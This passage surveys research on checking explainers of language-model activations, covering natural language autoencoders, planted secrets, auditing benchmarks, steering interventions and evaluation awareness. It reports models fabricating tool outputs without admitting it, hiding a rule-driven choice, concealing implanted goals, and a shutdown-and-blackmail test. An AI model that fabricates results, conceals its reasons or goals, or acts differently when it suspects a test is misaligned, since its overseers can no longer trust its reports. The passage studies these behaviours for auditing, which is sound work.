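The first concerns latent knowledge, meaning information that a model has picked up but can't or won't report. Qwen reads a blog post, an old piece of prose or an essay by a learner of English, and the NLA's descriptions should reveal the author's age group, the period of writing or the author's native language. The correct answers come from the records that accompany each collection, and the researchers removed any text that gave the answer away. To check that the knowledge was latent, they asked Qwen for the same facts in 32 phrasings. For almost every phrasing,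 Qwen was more accurate when it read the NLA's descriptions than when it read the text. The test won't suit every model, because a more capable one may have little latent knowledge of this sort for an NLA to reveal. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, did much better from the text alone than Qwen did with the NLA.

The second test checks whether the NLA's text shows why a model made a mistake. Qwen reads 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marks the correct option, and in the last it marks a wrong one. To find out whether the square caused a wrong answer to the last question, the researchers run the question five times with the square and five times without it. The square was responsible if Qwen chooses the marked option with it and the correct option without it, but not if Qwen gives the same wrong answer both ways. The researchers drop cases where Qwen's answers are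 inconsistent and keep 438 of each type, matched for difficulty. A language model then reads the NLA's description and estimates the probability that the square had an effect. The score measures how well these estimates separate the two groups.

This question is harder than the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked about the squares, because it is about what the target model would have done under different conditions rather than what the text contains.

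The third test is for silent fabrication. Qwen has to look up a fact, a citation or the status of a request, but the tool it needs is broken. The researchers kept tasks where Qwen reliably made up the missing information and didn't admit it. They know the information is false because they made the task impossible. A language model then looks for signs of fabrication in the NLA's text, such as the phrase "mock license records". On transcripts without fabrication, it raised a false alarm only about 1% of the time. But results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare versions of the NLA. The researchers also know only that Qwen invented the statement. If the NLA's text contains no sign of this, Qwen's activations may not have represented the statement as an invention.

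Tests with known answers showed that reconstruction can keep improving during long training while usefulness does not. Some test scores fell. Scores for hint influence and for the blog author's age stayed roughly flat after the first 100 iterations, and improved versions of the NLA did no better on these two tests.

Bazzani and Mossing offer different explanations for different tests. An NLA may drop details that do little for reconstruction, or the activations may contain little of the information to begin with. Age may be only weakly present in Qwen's activations, and it is at least hard to infer, since Opus 4.8 is also much worse at guessing age than period or native language. Activations may also contain little about what a model would have done without a hint. The secret-word results are more hopeful because scores kept rising for most of training, so the NLA may still have been learning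 to report information already in the activations. An answer key reveals the failure in each case, but not which explanation is correct.

### Whether planted facts are too easy to read

The main objection to planted truth is that planting may leave marks that natural learning doesn't. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 fine-tuned models, including some with secret words and some trained on false facts. They ran each model and its original on random web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, averaged the difference in their activations over the first five tokens, and translated this difference into the words it most resembled. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these words included "culinary".

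An agent with access to these results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. The same analysis found little or nothing in models trained broadly as chatbots. An explainer could therefore do very well on planted secrets and much worse on anything a model learned through normal training.

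Minder and colleagues think the marks come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time, even when the text is about something else. Their evidence is that removing this constant signal made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested better at predicting ordinary text.

A fairly simple remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Cywiński and colleagues had added ten unrelated examples for every relevant one in their Taboo and gender models for this reason, so the oracles' results on those secrets are less open to the objection. But mixing in unrelated text can also weaken what the researchers are trying to plant, so a tester may have to choose between a secret that is artificially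 easy to find and one that the model has barely learned. In one of Minder and colleagues' models, even a small amount of unrelated text reduced how well the model learned the false facts. Karvonen and colleagues think their added chat data is also why most of their bad-advice models behaved well on other subjects.

How the test models are trained can matter as much as which explainer is used. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 models. Some models learned from documents that described the behaviour and others from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using either a milder or a more robust form of training. An AI auditor investigated each model by chatting with it, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses at the planted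 behaviour.

Tools that used internal states, including activation oracles, raised the auditor's success rate from 40% to 47% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On the corresponding models that had learned from conversations, the average success rate stayed at about 34%. Oracles were among the best of these tools, beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. But on the models with the more robust training, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the auditor worse. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which also used oracles, likewise concludes that how easily researchers can interpret a behaviour depends strongly on how they planted it.

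Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced accurate clues when tested alone but did not help the auditor. The auditor might hardly use the tool, fail to separate the clues from noise, or fail to turn them into a guess. The best tool, which needed no access to the target model's internals, used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. The auditor succeeded 58% of the time with this tool, compared with 36% with chat alone.

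Even when facts are planted realistically, passing a test shows only that an explainer works on the kinds of fact tested. A secret word is a single, definite item that a model needs whenever it gives a hint. Cywiński and colleagues expect secrets that arise more naturally to be spread more widely through a model's activations, and therefore harder to extract. Progress on one kind of fact also doesn't guarantee progress on another. Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs became better at revealing secret words but no better at revealing whether a hint had caused a mistake. They recommend testing NLAs on a wide range of tasks. They also note that in one study of behaviour nobody had planted, explanations from activations were no more useful than the transcript alone for predicting how a model would respond to an edited prompt.

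## The view that every explanation is a hypothesis to be tested by intervention

An explainer that does well on planted secrets can still be wrong about the next activation it describes. Some researchers therefore treat each explanation as a hypothesis, however the explainer arrived at it, and test it on the target model instead of trying to decide whether the explainer is trustworthy in general. If an explanation describes an activation as a plan to rhyme with "rabbit", they change the activation, which is called an intervention, and see whether the rhyme changes.

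Šekrst and Geld call this the intervention standard, and point out that it was the usual way to verify an explanation for most of the field's short history. In their view, its strength is its independence from the explainer's training. That training cannot have adapted to the test, so a wrong explanation can fail it. An NLA's reconstruction score lacks this independence because the scoring model was trained alongside the model that wrote the text.

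### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Their standard example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might produce this same answer either by identifying Texas as the state and then recalling its capital, or by using a memorized direct link from Dallas to Austin.

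The researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal components contributed to which others on this one prompt. They manually grouped components with related meanings and labelled the groups. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and a more direct one. They treated this as a hypothesis about the model, and finalized the groups and labels before testing it.

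Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but hardly changed the group for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the group for naming a capital but hardly changed "Texas". The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the components for California. When they returned to the original prompt, suppressed the Texas components and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorized link from Dallas to Austin, this swap should not have produced the capital of California.

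The result is persuasive because it is specific. Almost any damage to a network can change its answer, but random damage is very unlikely to produce "Sacramento". *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures this specificity by dividing an intervention's effect on its intended target by its effect on everything else. If the ratio is near 1, the intervention can't be distinguished from general damage. A failed intervention can also be the fault of the test rather than the explanation. The paper's first steering code always pushed a component in the positive direction, even where the component represented its concept in reverse, so it measured an effect of exactly 0.0 where there was a real one.

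### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction cannot replace a test of this kind. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a text that identifies it, even if the text is wrong about what the activation does.

Proponents of this view imagine an explanation with two parts. One lists words that trigger the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. In that case, deleting the interpretation would not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation. An intervention could distinguish between the two interpretations. If the state does soften bad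 news, suppressing it should make the model blunter.

The Texas example is similar. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. Suppose a reconstructor recovered only "Texas" from each phrase, which Šekrst and Geld admit is a simplification. The two phrases would score equally well, but only the one about Dallas would give the reader any idea of how the model got to Austin.

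An obvious reply is that descriptions of a state's role do affect reconstruction. When Anthropic's researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in an NLA's text, the rebuilt activation moved far enough to change the target model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this but say that the score reflects the word's effect on the activation, not whether the word is true. The description was tested by the model's behaviour. Their argument is right about what a reconstruction score can establish, but it doesn't show how often the descriptions are false. That has to be determined by experiment.

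Šekrst and Geld propose that NLAs should report claims about a state's role in a separate field from identifying claims, and mark the role claims as hypotheses until someone has tested them. The test could take fairly little work. A researcher edits the claim and passes both versions of the text through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation doesn't move, the score is no evidence for the claim. If it does move, the researcher adds the difference to the target model's activation and checks whether the model behaves as the claim implies. Šekrst and Geld would accept untested claims in exploratory work, but in an audit they would want a claim to pass before it was recorded.

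### Neuron labels under test

An early study shows how far prediction scores and intervention results can differ. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, sampled from the small minority whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. (This group is different from the Huang and colleagues who built the concept decoder.)

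They first observed the neurons without intervening. For each label, they collected sentences containing words that fitted the label and sentences containing words that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the words that fitted its label, and only 50% of the words that activated the neuron fitted the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Among these labels, those with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

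Part of the reason is that simulation scoring favours labels that are too broad. OpenAI scored each label on ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" turns up in the sample. If 1% of passages contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

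$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 0.05,$$

so about 95% of the time the random passages would not expose the error. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately choosing words that the label covered.

Huang and colleagues intervened on neurons to test whether the target model used them in the way their labels implied. GPT-2 XL, for example, can complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a set of neurons carries the year, researchers can record the neurons' values while the model reads "The year after 2000 is", insert those values while it reads the sentence about 2023, and expect "2001". The team ran such swaps on tasks like converting units, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. They swapped varying shares of the neurons, starting with those whose labels best matched the concept.

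On most tasks, editing neurons chosen using GPT-4's labels worked about as well as editing neurons chosen at random. Labels about numbers did better than chance, but still far worse than the simple method of choosing the neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words.

Huang and colleagues never found a task where changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, and they suspect that single neurons are the wrong thing to explain. A label could still be accurate about when a neuron activates, even if the neuron shares its function with hundreds of others. But a reader would be mistaken to take the label as an account of how the model makes its predictions. These results concern a small model and GPT-4's first attempts at labelling, so they are weak evidence of how accurate an NLA is today.

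### Steering with an edited explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply the intervention standard to their own NLAs. They recommend using an NLA to generate hypotheses, then checking them with other methods, which often take more resources. In one case, they checked by searching the training data for the cause of unexpected replies in foreign languages. In others, they intervened using the NLA's own reconstructor.

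They returned to the couplet about the carrot, where the NLA's text had suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end the next line on "rabbit". They rewrote the text so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original text $z$ and the edited text $z'$ into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the target model's activation $h$ at the line break:

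$$\Delta = AR(z') - AR(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Once $\alpha$ reached 0.5, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line on "mouse" or "house". The method succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

In a stricter version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, instead of adding the difference, and Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. But the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. So the NLA for Opus may have been reading a layer that matters less for the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that the plan may be spread over several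 tokens, or that the reconstruction may not be good enough.

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the vector may have just made the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt stated a rule that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Without the rule, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, though the NLA's text did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations of the activation at the end of the rule, and steered the model with the average difference. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

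This is better evidence than the couplet, because the edit contained no request for an odd number. But the behaviour is fragile. The rate of even answers changed greatly with the size of the stated reward, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

### What steering can show

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the reward experiment as evidence that the NLA had captured a belief the model held before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. On this reading, the experiment shows that the state is causally connected to the choice, but not whether it is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards a particular output.

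The edit might also work by putting information into the activation that wasn't already there. Suppose the NLA had invented its remark about the reward. The edit would still produce two texts that differ in whether even numbers are good or bad, and the difference between their reconstructions might still push the model towards odd numbers. To test for this, researchers could make the same edit to a text written by someone without access to the activation. If that worked equally well, the experiment would be better evidence that the reconstructor can write activations than that the verbalizer can read them.

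*VERS* contains a larger set of single edits and has the same gap. The NLA described a small reasoning model's activations at paragraph breaks in its solutions to maths problems. The experimenter replaced each description's prediction of the next paragraph with either a prediction of doubt ("Wait, let me double-check that") or a prediction that the solution would continue. The table shows how often the model's next paragraph then opened with doubt.

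| Added at the paragraph break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The edits clearly pushed the model toward their meaning, and random vectors did not. But *VERS* acknowledges that it did not try generic handwritten texts, so nobody knows whether the NLA's own descriptions contributed to the effect.

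Even a successful edit may work by pushing the model towards a particular output rather than by changing what it reasons from. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test for this difference. Its models learned to track a value through a series of steps with known rules. The researchers then changed the internal representation of one value and left the written working as it was. If they change a 3 to a 5, the model should write 7 when the next step is to add two, and 10 when the next step is to double. An edit that only pushed the output towards 7 would fail the doubling test. The models did compute from the edited value, but the paper cautions that other successful edits needn't work this way. A comparable test of the reward experiment would need more than one request. For example, a model that now expected a penalty for even numbers should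 also avoid them when the user lets it choose any number.

### A tool result that the model ignored

Attribution graphs can test an NLA's account without using its reconstructor. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its auditors gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA's text, the model had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to that answer. The text also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore took these references as a sign that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

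The graph contained components for "ends in 91" that were active before the model called the tool, and these influenced the final answer more than a component for "ends in 92" at the tool's result did. This supports the NLA's account of where 491 came from, but it is not evidence about whether the model meant to mislead anyone. By the standard of the Dallas example, the graph is itself a hypothesis. Suppressing the "ends in 91" components and checking whether the model then reports 492 would test it directly.

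### Does the model believe it is being tested?

Auditors particularly want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so, because its good behaviour might not continue after release. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and wrote nothing about being tested, but the NLA's text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

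Nobody can observe the model's belief directly. Instead, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to strengthen or weaken it, and checked whether the NLA's output changed to match. They took explanations at 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, and counted a transcript as aware if a grading model found a reference to being evaluated in any of them. They tried three manipulations:

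- They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion.
- They steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, using the difference between its activations on a prompt that said it was undergoing testing and on a matched prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, the NLA's rate rose or fell accordingly.
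- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

They conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness of evaluation, but only as a relative measure. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is being tested a fifth of the time. The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, the NLA showed awareness less often than the model said it suspected a test. The NLA's text contained no sign of the suspicion even next to the words that expressed it.

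Šekrst and Geld agree that some state in the model tracks the difference between evaluations and ordinary use, but they deny that the experiments show that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that tracked only artificial wording, or the layout of a benchmark question, would respond to the same changes.

This worry is realistic, at least for probes. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, using benchmark questions as examples of evaluation and casual user requests as examples of deployment. Another model then rewrote real user requests as benchmark items, such as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5% of these as evaluation, and none of the conversational test prompts. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout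 rather than style.

When Devbunova trained the probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. But the test prompts came from the same four collections as the training prompts, so the probe may just have learned to recognize the collections. The low error rate therefore doesn't establish that the model represents evaluation separately from format.

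Unlike a probe, an NLA isn't trained to separate these two kinds of prompt, but some of the realism edits also changed the layout. One turned a formal chemistry question into a chatty message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The steering experiment is less open to this objection because its vector came from an explicit statement about testing. However, it shows only that an idea researchers put into the activations can appear in the NLA's explanations, not that the idea was there before.

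Testing the NLA on real requests in benchmark format would help, but it wouldn't settle the dispute. A model could reasonably infer from a multiple-choice layout that it is being tested, so a state that depends on format might still be a belief. It would be better to test what the state does. If it is a belief about being tested, suppressing it should change the model's behavior in situations where being tested would matter to it, but not how it handles multiple-choice questions.

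Šekrst and Geld argue more broadly that verifying an NLA's hypotheses by other means works for ordinary behaviour but not for hidden objectives or strategic deception, where a released model comes with no known answers to check against. This is a little too strong, because the steering check they propose doesn't need known answers. It does need some behaviour that would differ if the hypothesis were true, and an auditor may not be able to produce that behaviour if the model is waiting for a rare opportunity to act on a hidden goal.

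### The cost of testing

Intervention has traditionally taken a lot of work. In 2025, Anthropic said that understanding the mechanisms in its graphs took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

Automation has since made part of this much cheaper. The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to group and label the components, at a cost of 3 to 6 cents for a heavily simplified graph and 61 cents for a denser one. By automated measures, its groups are as interpretable as those that people make. This produces hypotheses faster, but somebody still has to test them. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, automated the testing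 as well. They ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B, swapping one entity for another, such as Texas for California. Their labelled groups beat both random groups and groups with a similar amount of influence. They used factual prompts in four subject areas, where it is easy to say in advance what a swap should do, but it is much harder to say what suppressing a suspicion or a motive should do.

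NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so auditors have to decide where to look before they have any hypotheses to test.

A less obvious problem is that the graphs depend on another learned model. Lindsey and colleagues replaced parts of Claude with a cross-layer transcoder to draw them. This is a network trained to reproduce the output of those parts using components that are easier to interpret, but its components may not correspond to anything in Claude. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder gave the right outputs but turned a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations. The usual training penalty on using many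 components at a time can encourage this. In the Dallas example, this error would remove Texas from the graph and connect Dallas directly to Austin. There is therefore less reason to suspect this error in a graph that contains an intermediate step than in one that doesn't.

Interventions reduce the problem because researchers can observe their effects in the original model. The answer "Sacramento", for example, came from Claude rather than the transcoder. But some interventions are better checks than others. Lindsey and colleagues hold some of the model's activations fixed during an intervention, so some of the predicted effects on other components will appear whether or not the graph is right. They regard changes in the model's final output as the most important evidence because their method cannot guarantee those changes.

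## The view that the explained model should be made easier to read

Checking an explainer with prediction scores, planted secrets or interventions leaves the target model unchanged. Some researchers think the remedy is to change the target model rather than improve the checks. Ordinary training rewards a language model for predicting text and does nothing to keep its activations interpretable, so there may be no simple description of them for an explainer to find. The most radical proposal is to use models so simple that they need no explainer. Milder proposals are to train a model so that chosen information stays easy to find in its activations, or to train it to explain itself.

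### Models simple enough to need no explainer

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that a separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and its user can't tell when. When something goes wrong, the user also has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

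Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A model can imitate another one well while using different inputs.

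Rudin's alternative is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. Otherwise they predict no arrest. On records from Broward County, Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. A defendant can see exactly what the rules do and object to them, for instance because they predict an arrest for every 19-year-old man.

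Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but makes this claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests. Raw text doesn't come in that form, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can generate conversation. The main objection to simple models is therefore that they can't do what large language models do.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) measured how much capability a model loses when its structure is made simpler. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. The part of the network needed for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One such part, which closes a string with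 the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

The researchers understood some of these parts well enough to predict mistakes. One model tracked how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

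A more modest kind of interpretability may cost much less. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. Just before its output, an extra module divides the model's internal state into contributions from named concepts. The score $\ell_y$ for a possible next token $y$ is then

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

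where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever no concept accounts for. Suppose the score for "goal" is 5, made up of 3 from "football", 0.5 from "business planning" and 1.5 from the remainder. Removing the "football" contribution lowers the score by exactly 3, so nobody has to run an experiment to find out whether the explanation predicts the effect.

The module made training slightly less efficient, but the loss did not grow over a thousandfold range of computation. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is a good answer to the capability objection for models of that size, though nobody has yet tried the method on the largest models.

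Steerling-8B still relies partly on a learned explainer. Its developers reduced hundreds of millions of tags to about 33,000 concepts and trained an annotator to label more than a trillion tokens of text with them. If a concept called "sports" also carried information about gender, its contribution to the score would still be exact, but its name would leave out gender. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They promise answers to specific questions about an output, not an understanding of every part of the model.

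### Keeping chosen content readable

Dingeto proposes a less drastic change. After an audit in which NLAs scored well on reconstruction while making false claims, Dingeto developed RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. Researchers first designate some content that they want to be able to read from the activations. They then attach small linear predictors, called heads, to one layer of the target model and train them together with it. The combined loss is

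$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}(h, y),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, $h$ is the activation, $y$ is the designated content and $w$ sets how much the heads matter. Since both terms adjust the target model's weights, the model learns to store $y$ in a form that a linear predictor can use.

The correct values of $y$ have to come from outside the model. Dingeto also trained a target model to bring its activations closer to an NLA's reconstructions of them. This destroyed readable content at every strength tested, although the model still predicted text as well as before. A reconstruction lacks some of the original information, and training can most easily make an activation resemble it by removing that information too. RECAP's targets are facts about the text, such as whether a certain word occurred, so simplifying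 the activation doesn't make them easier to predict.

The heads can't be used to judge the result, because they train together with the target model and the two might adapt to each other in ways that help no other reader. Dingeto therefore reports only the accuracy of new probes fitted after training. In a run with 512 designated words, the heads achieved a low loss, but new probes showed that nothing had become readable. Most words are missing from most passages, so the heads had learned to predict "absent" every time. Giving the rarer "present" cases more weight solved the problem.

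The first target models were small networks trained on invented stories. Each story named a person, a place and an object before the point where Dingeto took the activation, and an activity and an ending after it. In all five runs, new probes recovered the designated facts with 100% accuracy. Prediction loss rose by 0.001 nats, which means that the probability the model gave to the correct next token typically fell by about 0.1%.

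New NLAs trained on these models stated the designated facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. But making the target model easier to read did not stop the NLAs from inventing activities and endings, which the activation could not contain. In one test, 706 of 800 such claims were false.

Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters, and designated 64 common words. The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a passage containing a word higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. New probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the RECAP model and 0.77 to 0.80 on a control model that had the same training without heads. The estimated increase in prediction loss was 0.010 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.015 to +0.034, so there may have been no increase. Designating 512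 words raised the loss much more, by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 13% to 18%.

The verbalizers improved much less than the probes. For the RECAP model, an NLA's statements that a word had occurred in the recent text were right 44% to 46% of the time, compared with 6% or less for the control. Later versions reached up to 63%. A probe set to find the same share of the words was right about 80% of the time, so the activation contained information that the verbalizer's text left out. Neither a larger NLA nor a direct reward for true statements closed the gap. Dingeto concludes that auditors should take claims from the verbalizer's text and check them with the probe.

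RECAP's main limitation is that it covers only content that somebody designated in advance. In all eight runs with heads, other words were no easier to read than in the control model, so RECAP doesn't help an auditor who is worried about a goal nobody has thought of. Anyone could also have found the designated words in the Pythia experiment by looking at the text. Designating whether the model suspects a test would be more useful, but training the heads would then require thousands of examples where researchers already knew the answer.

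Readable content may also have little effect on what the model does. When Dingeto swapped the activations that held the designated content, the model's behaviour hardly changed. Šekrst and Geld would not accept even a true description of such content as an explanation.

An outside auditor also cannot apply RECAP to a finished model without training it further. Even developers have to keep using the heads whenever they train the model again. When Dingeto continued training the Pythia model without them, most of the improvement disappeared within 250 steps, though using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. Existing probes can become less accurate when the target model changes, but here even new probes could no longer read the content well.

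### Training a model to explain itself

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the privileged access hypothesis, which is that a model trained to explain its own internal computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. The model may have this advantage because it already has the machinery to use its own activations.

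They tested it on three tasks, and took the correct answers from existing interpretability methods:

- Describing a component of the target model's activations. The correct answers came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of descriptions that language models had written after seeing text that activated each component.
- Predicting the effect of a swap. The target model completes "Paris is the capital of", but with some activations taken from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer changes, and to what. The researchers found the correct answers by performing the swaps.
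- Predicting the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question. Here they ran the target model with and without the hint.

In each case, the explainer was a trained copy of the target model and the target itself was left unchanged, so "self-explanation" is a slightly loose description. The table compares these copies with explainers built from a different model. The component scores are average grades out of 100 from a language model judge, and the other scores are the percentage of exactly correct answers.

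| Task | Target model | Copy of the target | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing components | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 |
| Predicting swaps | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Predicting swaps | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 |

The advantage held in both directions, so one model being better at explaining can't alone account for it. The advantage also depended on training. Without any training, Qwen3-8B correctly predicted only 5% of the swaps and 9% of the hint results.

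It is less clear that the copies did well by inspecting their own internal states. On the component task, Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, did as well as the copy, scoring 77.0. Li and colleagues found that explainers generally did better the more their activations resembled the target's. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that even genuine privileged access would not by itself show introspection, because a model can use its internal states without representing anything about them.

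The swap results support the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues trained the Qwen copy without the swapped activation, its score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, still higher than the Llama explainer's score with the activation. The copy's main advantage may be that it processes text the way the target does and can therefore work out what the target would do, so its good predictions don't necessarily mean that it reads activations.

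Other tests of privileged access have given conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to predict the results of editing prompts and found no advantage for models predicting themselves. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends treating the hypothesis with caution.

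### Where the training labels come from

A model trained to explain itself is still a learned explainer, and it can inherit the errors of whatever tool labelled its training data. The risk differs between the three tasks because the labels for swaps and hints record what the target model did, whereas a component's label is another language model's interpretation. Li and colleagues examined 100 component descriptions that the judge had given the lowest score, and attributed 43.5% of them to a faulty label and only about 27% to the explainer. For example, the explainer correctly described one component, which responded to phrases like "rather than", as marking comparisons and contrasts, but the label referred to technical terms about computing.

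An explainer can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on, at least when the labels' errors are not systematic, as Covert and colleagues found with Shapley values. If the labelling tool always missed the same kind of component, the explainer would probably learn to miss it too, and scoring the explainer against that tool's labels would not reveal the mistake.

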